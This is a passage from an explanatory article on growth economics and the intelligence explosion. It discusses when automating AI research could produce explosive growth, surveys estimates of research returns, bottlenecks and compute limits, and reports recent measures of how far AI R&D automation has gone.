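*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same comparison with population growth to progress in AI itself. Software that needs less computing power lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so efficiency gains act as "population growth for AI labor". In that model, capability gains alone cannot sustain exponential progress, because the number of AI researchers stays fixed.

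More chips also mean more AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity had doubled about every ten months over the previous six years, far faster than 30 percent a year. Companies use most of their chips for other things, and chip production can't grow faster than the rest of the economy forever. But spending on information processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of US GDP, which leaves room for many more doublings.

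In a first-wave economy, if research labor grows by 30 percent a year, the growth rate also rises by 30 percent a year, from 2 percent to about 40 percent after a decade. The same happens in a second-wave economy where the number of products follows the human population. If the number of products follows AI labor instead, variety expands by 30 percent a year, which adds about 10 percentage points to income growth on the same assumption about its value. Total growth is then 12 percent, though each product improves no faster than before. This result is hard to take literally for long, because after 23 years there would be a thousand times as many products, and the model assumes that people would still value each additional 1 percent of variety as much as before.

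### How fast a level effect can be

Level effects can be large and fast. By Jones's accounting, they supplied more than 80 percent of US growth since 1950. Income per person grew 2 percent a year. More education contributed about 0.5 percentage points of that, a larger share of people in research 0.7, better use of talent and other resources 0.3, and a larger share of people in work 0.2. All four must eventually level off. The remaining 0.3 points came from population growth, the only source that can continue indefinitely in a semi-endogenous model.

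AI could compress a level effect into a much shorter period. Suppose research labor rises a thousandfold over ten years, on top of its usual growth, in the semi-endogenous economy with 1−φ = 3.1. Growth in income per person climbs to 24 percent by the end of the decade, falls to about 4 percent within another ten years, and eventually returns to 2 percent. Income per person rises fivefold over the first decade, which would take about 80 years at 2 percent growth.

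## When better technology creates more research labor

For most of history, better technology created more research labor because new ideas raised output, the extra output supported a larger population, and more people had more ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argued that AI could restore this feedback loop. By Davidson's figures, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900.

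The earliest of these figures are very uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that population size mattered. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another, and their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. Five regions are a small sample, though, and Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

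The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Income growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating and has stayed near 2 percent a year. Davidson thought it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains this steady growth, partly because most other explanations rest on knife-edge conditions. His report cites Jones's 1999 paper for this objection. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, Davidson expected income growth to slow too, unless advanced AI arrived.

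AI that could replace workers would restore the feedback loop, because extra output could then fund more AI labor. Davidson estimated a more than 10 percent chance that world output would grow by over 30 percent a year at some point this century. He combined a chance of over 30 percent that such AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one third that it would then speed up growth that much. Most experts were far more cautious. All those in the survey Davidson relied on thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100, though the survey gave them no information about what AI might do.

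### Fully automated research

In Davidson's loop, the economy has to grow before it can pay for more AI labor. A loop based on software alone is faster, because more efficient programs let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, who can then improve the programs further.

To put this into the semi-endogenous model, let A be the efficiency of AI software. The equation for ideas also needs the exponent λ (lambda) on research labor, which Jones set to 1 in 1999:

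Ȧ = δ · L_A^λ · A^φ

When added researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, L_A is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation, with ∝ for "is proportional to", gives

Ȧ ∝ A^(φ+λ), and therefore Ȧ/A ∝ A^(λ−(1−φ))

If λ is greater than 1−φ, growth accelerates and A reaches infinity in finite time. If the two are equal, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth fades. Full automation therefore has the same effect in Jones's framework as raising φ by λ. A semi-endogenous economy with φ = 0.5 and λ = 1 would then behave as if φ were 1.5, well above 1, the threshold for explosive growth.

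Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, state the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/(1−φ), which has to exceed 1. The ratio measures how many times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1, the three values of 1−φ that come up most often lead to very different outcomes:

| Technology | 1−φ | r | φ+λ | Growth after full automation |
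|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | −1.1 | fades |
| AI software | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | roughly constant |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 1.8 | accelerates to a singularity |

For chips, starting from the historical growth rate of 35 percent a year, the formula puts the singularity only 3.6 years after full automation. But a better chip design can't run AI researchers until a factory has made the chips, and building a factory takes years. New software can be used almost immediately, so most of the debate is about software, although its value of r is close to the threshold.

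In a first-wave model, φ is already 1, so any positive λ leads to an explosion. With λ = 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, the explosion happens after 50 years. A second-wave economy also explodes if the number of products follows the human population, but not if new products absorb AI researchers as fast as those researchers are added.

Davidson found this kind of absorption hard to believe in Peretto's model. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, whereas many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that a law against new firms would send output to infinity. Even so, Davidson thought exponential long-run growth was slightly more likely because of the model, since markets might balance growth in some similar way.

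### Partial automation in several sectors

Research doesn't have to be fully automated for growth to explode if several kinds of technology improve together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Better software and chips speed up research, and higher output pays for more of it. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops, one technological and one economic, are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In the model, automating 17 percent of research is enough if the automation covers only software and hardware, and 13 percent is enough if it covers all sectors.

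A simplified version of the model, with λ = 1, gives the same thresholds. Let f be the share of the work that AI does, and suppose that 1 percent more AI labor always raises research effort by f percent. The amount of AI labor depends on software efficiency, chip performance and spending on chips. If AI labor rises by 1 percent, research effort rises by f percent in both software and hardware. Software eventually becomes f percent better, because 1−φ is 1 there, while chips eventually become f/0.2, or 5f, percent better, because 1−φ is only 0.2.

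Together, these add 6f percent to AI labor. Each round of improvement is larger than the one before if 6f is more than 1, that is, if f is more than one sixth, or about 17 percent.

The economic loop adds about 1.5f, because AI raises output and people can spend the extra output on chips. Output rises by f percent because AI also does that share of ordinary work. It rises by roughly another 0.5f percent because general technology improves by f/3.1 percent and the economy then invests more. This second figure assumes that capital earns a third of income. The total is now 7.5f, which exceeds 1 when f is above 13 percent.

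Most of the total comes from hardware, so the low thresholds depend on chip research staying as productive as it was under Moore's Law. If 1−φ for chips rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the threshold for software and hardware research would rise from 17 to 33 percent.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. It reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and the other sectors are 5 percent automated. In the simplified version, software contributes 1 to the total, hardware 0.25 and the rest of the economy about 0.07. Software alone would therefore give constant growth, and the automation elsewhere makes growth explosive. But if r for software were below about 0.68, 5 percent automation elsewhere would not be enough.

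### How uncertain the software estimate is

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares its estimate of r with earlier ones. The ranges in the table are 90 or 95 percent intervals.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

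Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The paper's own estimate, 1.07, is the most relevant in one respect, because it measures the efficiency of running a model, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the available chips. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for vision and language models concern the efficiency of training. When the paper drew all its inputs at random from plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases, but it warns against reading this figure as a probability.

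There are reasons to distrust the higher estimates of r. Computing power grew quickly over the same years as research effort, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from larger computers. Chan and colleagues think this biases r upward. They also note that Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

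Using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1−φ, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if research were fully automated and nothing else held it back. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, which is the opposite of what duplicated work would cause. With λ at 1 and the same r, the same method still gives just under two years, so the timing depends less on λ than on whether r is above 1.

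### How many researchers can work at once

If λ is below 1, each additional researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

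The limit can rise as technology improves. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and the outcome depends on how fast it improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
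- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, a historical r below 1 still rules out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict one. The historical estimates come from much smaller research workforces than automation could create. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands.

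AI researchers can share code and results immediately, and a new copy needs no training. Trammell expects these advantages over people to produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a million people would. Hardly anyone has yet studied how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving AI teams of different sizes the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

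### The tasks that AI can't do yet

The thresholds of 13 and 17 percent assume that more AI labor always helps, even if people still do most of the work. Many economists doubt this because of what Jones calls weak links. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made an early version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth settles at 2 percent, and workers still earn about two thirds of income although they have almost no tasks left.

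Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. In the extreme case, where every project needs every task in fixed proportions, AI that did 90 percent of the tasks instantly and for free would let people concentrate on the other 10 percent and finish ten times as many projects. AI could not raise that number further without performing more of the tasks.

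Using historical US data, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of workers doing the same kinds of task. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster than workers, and much of the benefit comes later. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti's projections make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

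The reply is that automating more tasks raises the limit set by the tasks people still do. In the extreme case above, the limit doubles whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, in its baseline, each doubling of research effort cuts the human share of AI research by a factor of about 2.5. Because the model lets AI labor partly make up for scarce human labor, this raises the limit on research 11-fold. A doubling of the limit would be enough, and the limit rises by at least that much in 85 percent of the simulated cases.

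This estimate relies on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and it assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is. Choosing which experiment to run may take five minutes, but it could be among the last things AI learns to do well. If so, the human share would shrink much more slowly than the estimate suggests.

Explosive progress in AI software also doesn't have to produce explosive growth in income. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs. AI's narrow capabilities could improve rapidly while its broad ones lagged far behind.

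### Whether computing power limits AI research

AI researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments. If they could make up for a shortage of it by choosing experiments more carefully, the condition for explosive growth would still be λ > 1−φ. If each idea needed a large experiment however clever the researchers were, a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit research. Growth would then explode only if φ were above 1, in which case human researchers alone could have caused the explosion.

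Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to try to determine which case is right. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how readily a company can replace one with the other. If it is above 1, labor can largely make up for missing computing power, while at zero the company needs both in fixed proportions.

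Their first model treats all research computing alike and yields an elasticity estimate of 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and its estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better software doesn't help in the second model because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

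Neither result is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. In the second model, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious weakness in a study of how companies choose that number.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. Better prediction methods would reduce the need for large experiments, and AI could work on finding them. But some improvements work only at large scale, so small experiments can give misleading results. Time is also a constraint, since a training run can last three months or more and adding researchers doesn't necessarily shorten it.

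### How far automation has gone

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March. In October, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Their methods achieved 15 and 2 percent of its gain. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

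The 17 percent threshold requires automation in both software and hardware research, and hardware supplies five sixths of the feedback. The 26 percent figure covers only software research, so it doesn't show that the economy has passed the threshold. In the simplified model, that automation contributes only 0.26 of the 1 needed, even if every AI company had reached Anthropic's level.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop more directly, using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. They measured AI capabilities with an Epoch AI index. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each one-point rise has made it about 9 percent more productive. They call this a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the effect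 has been growing.
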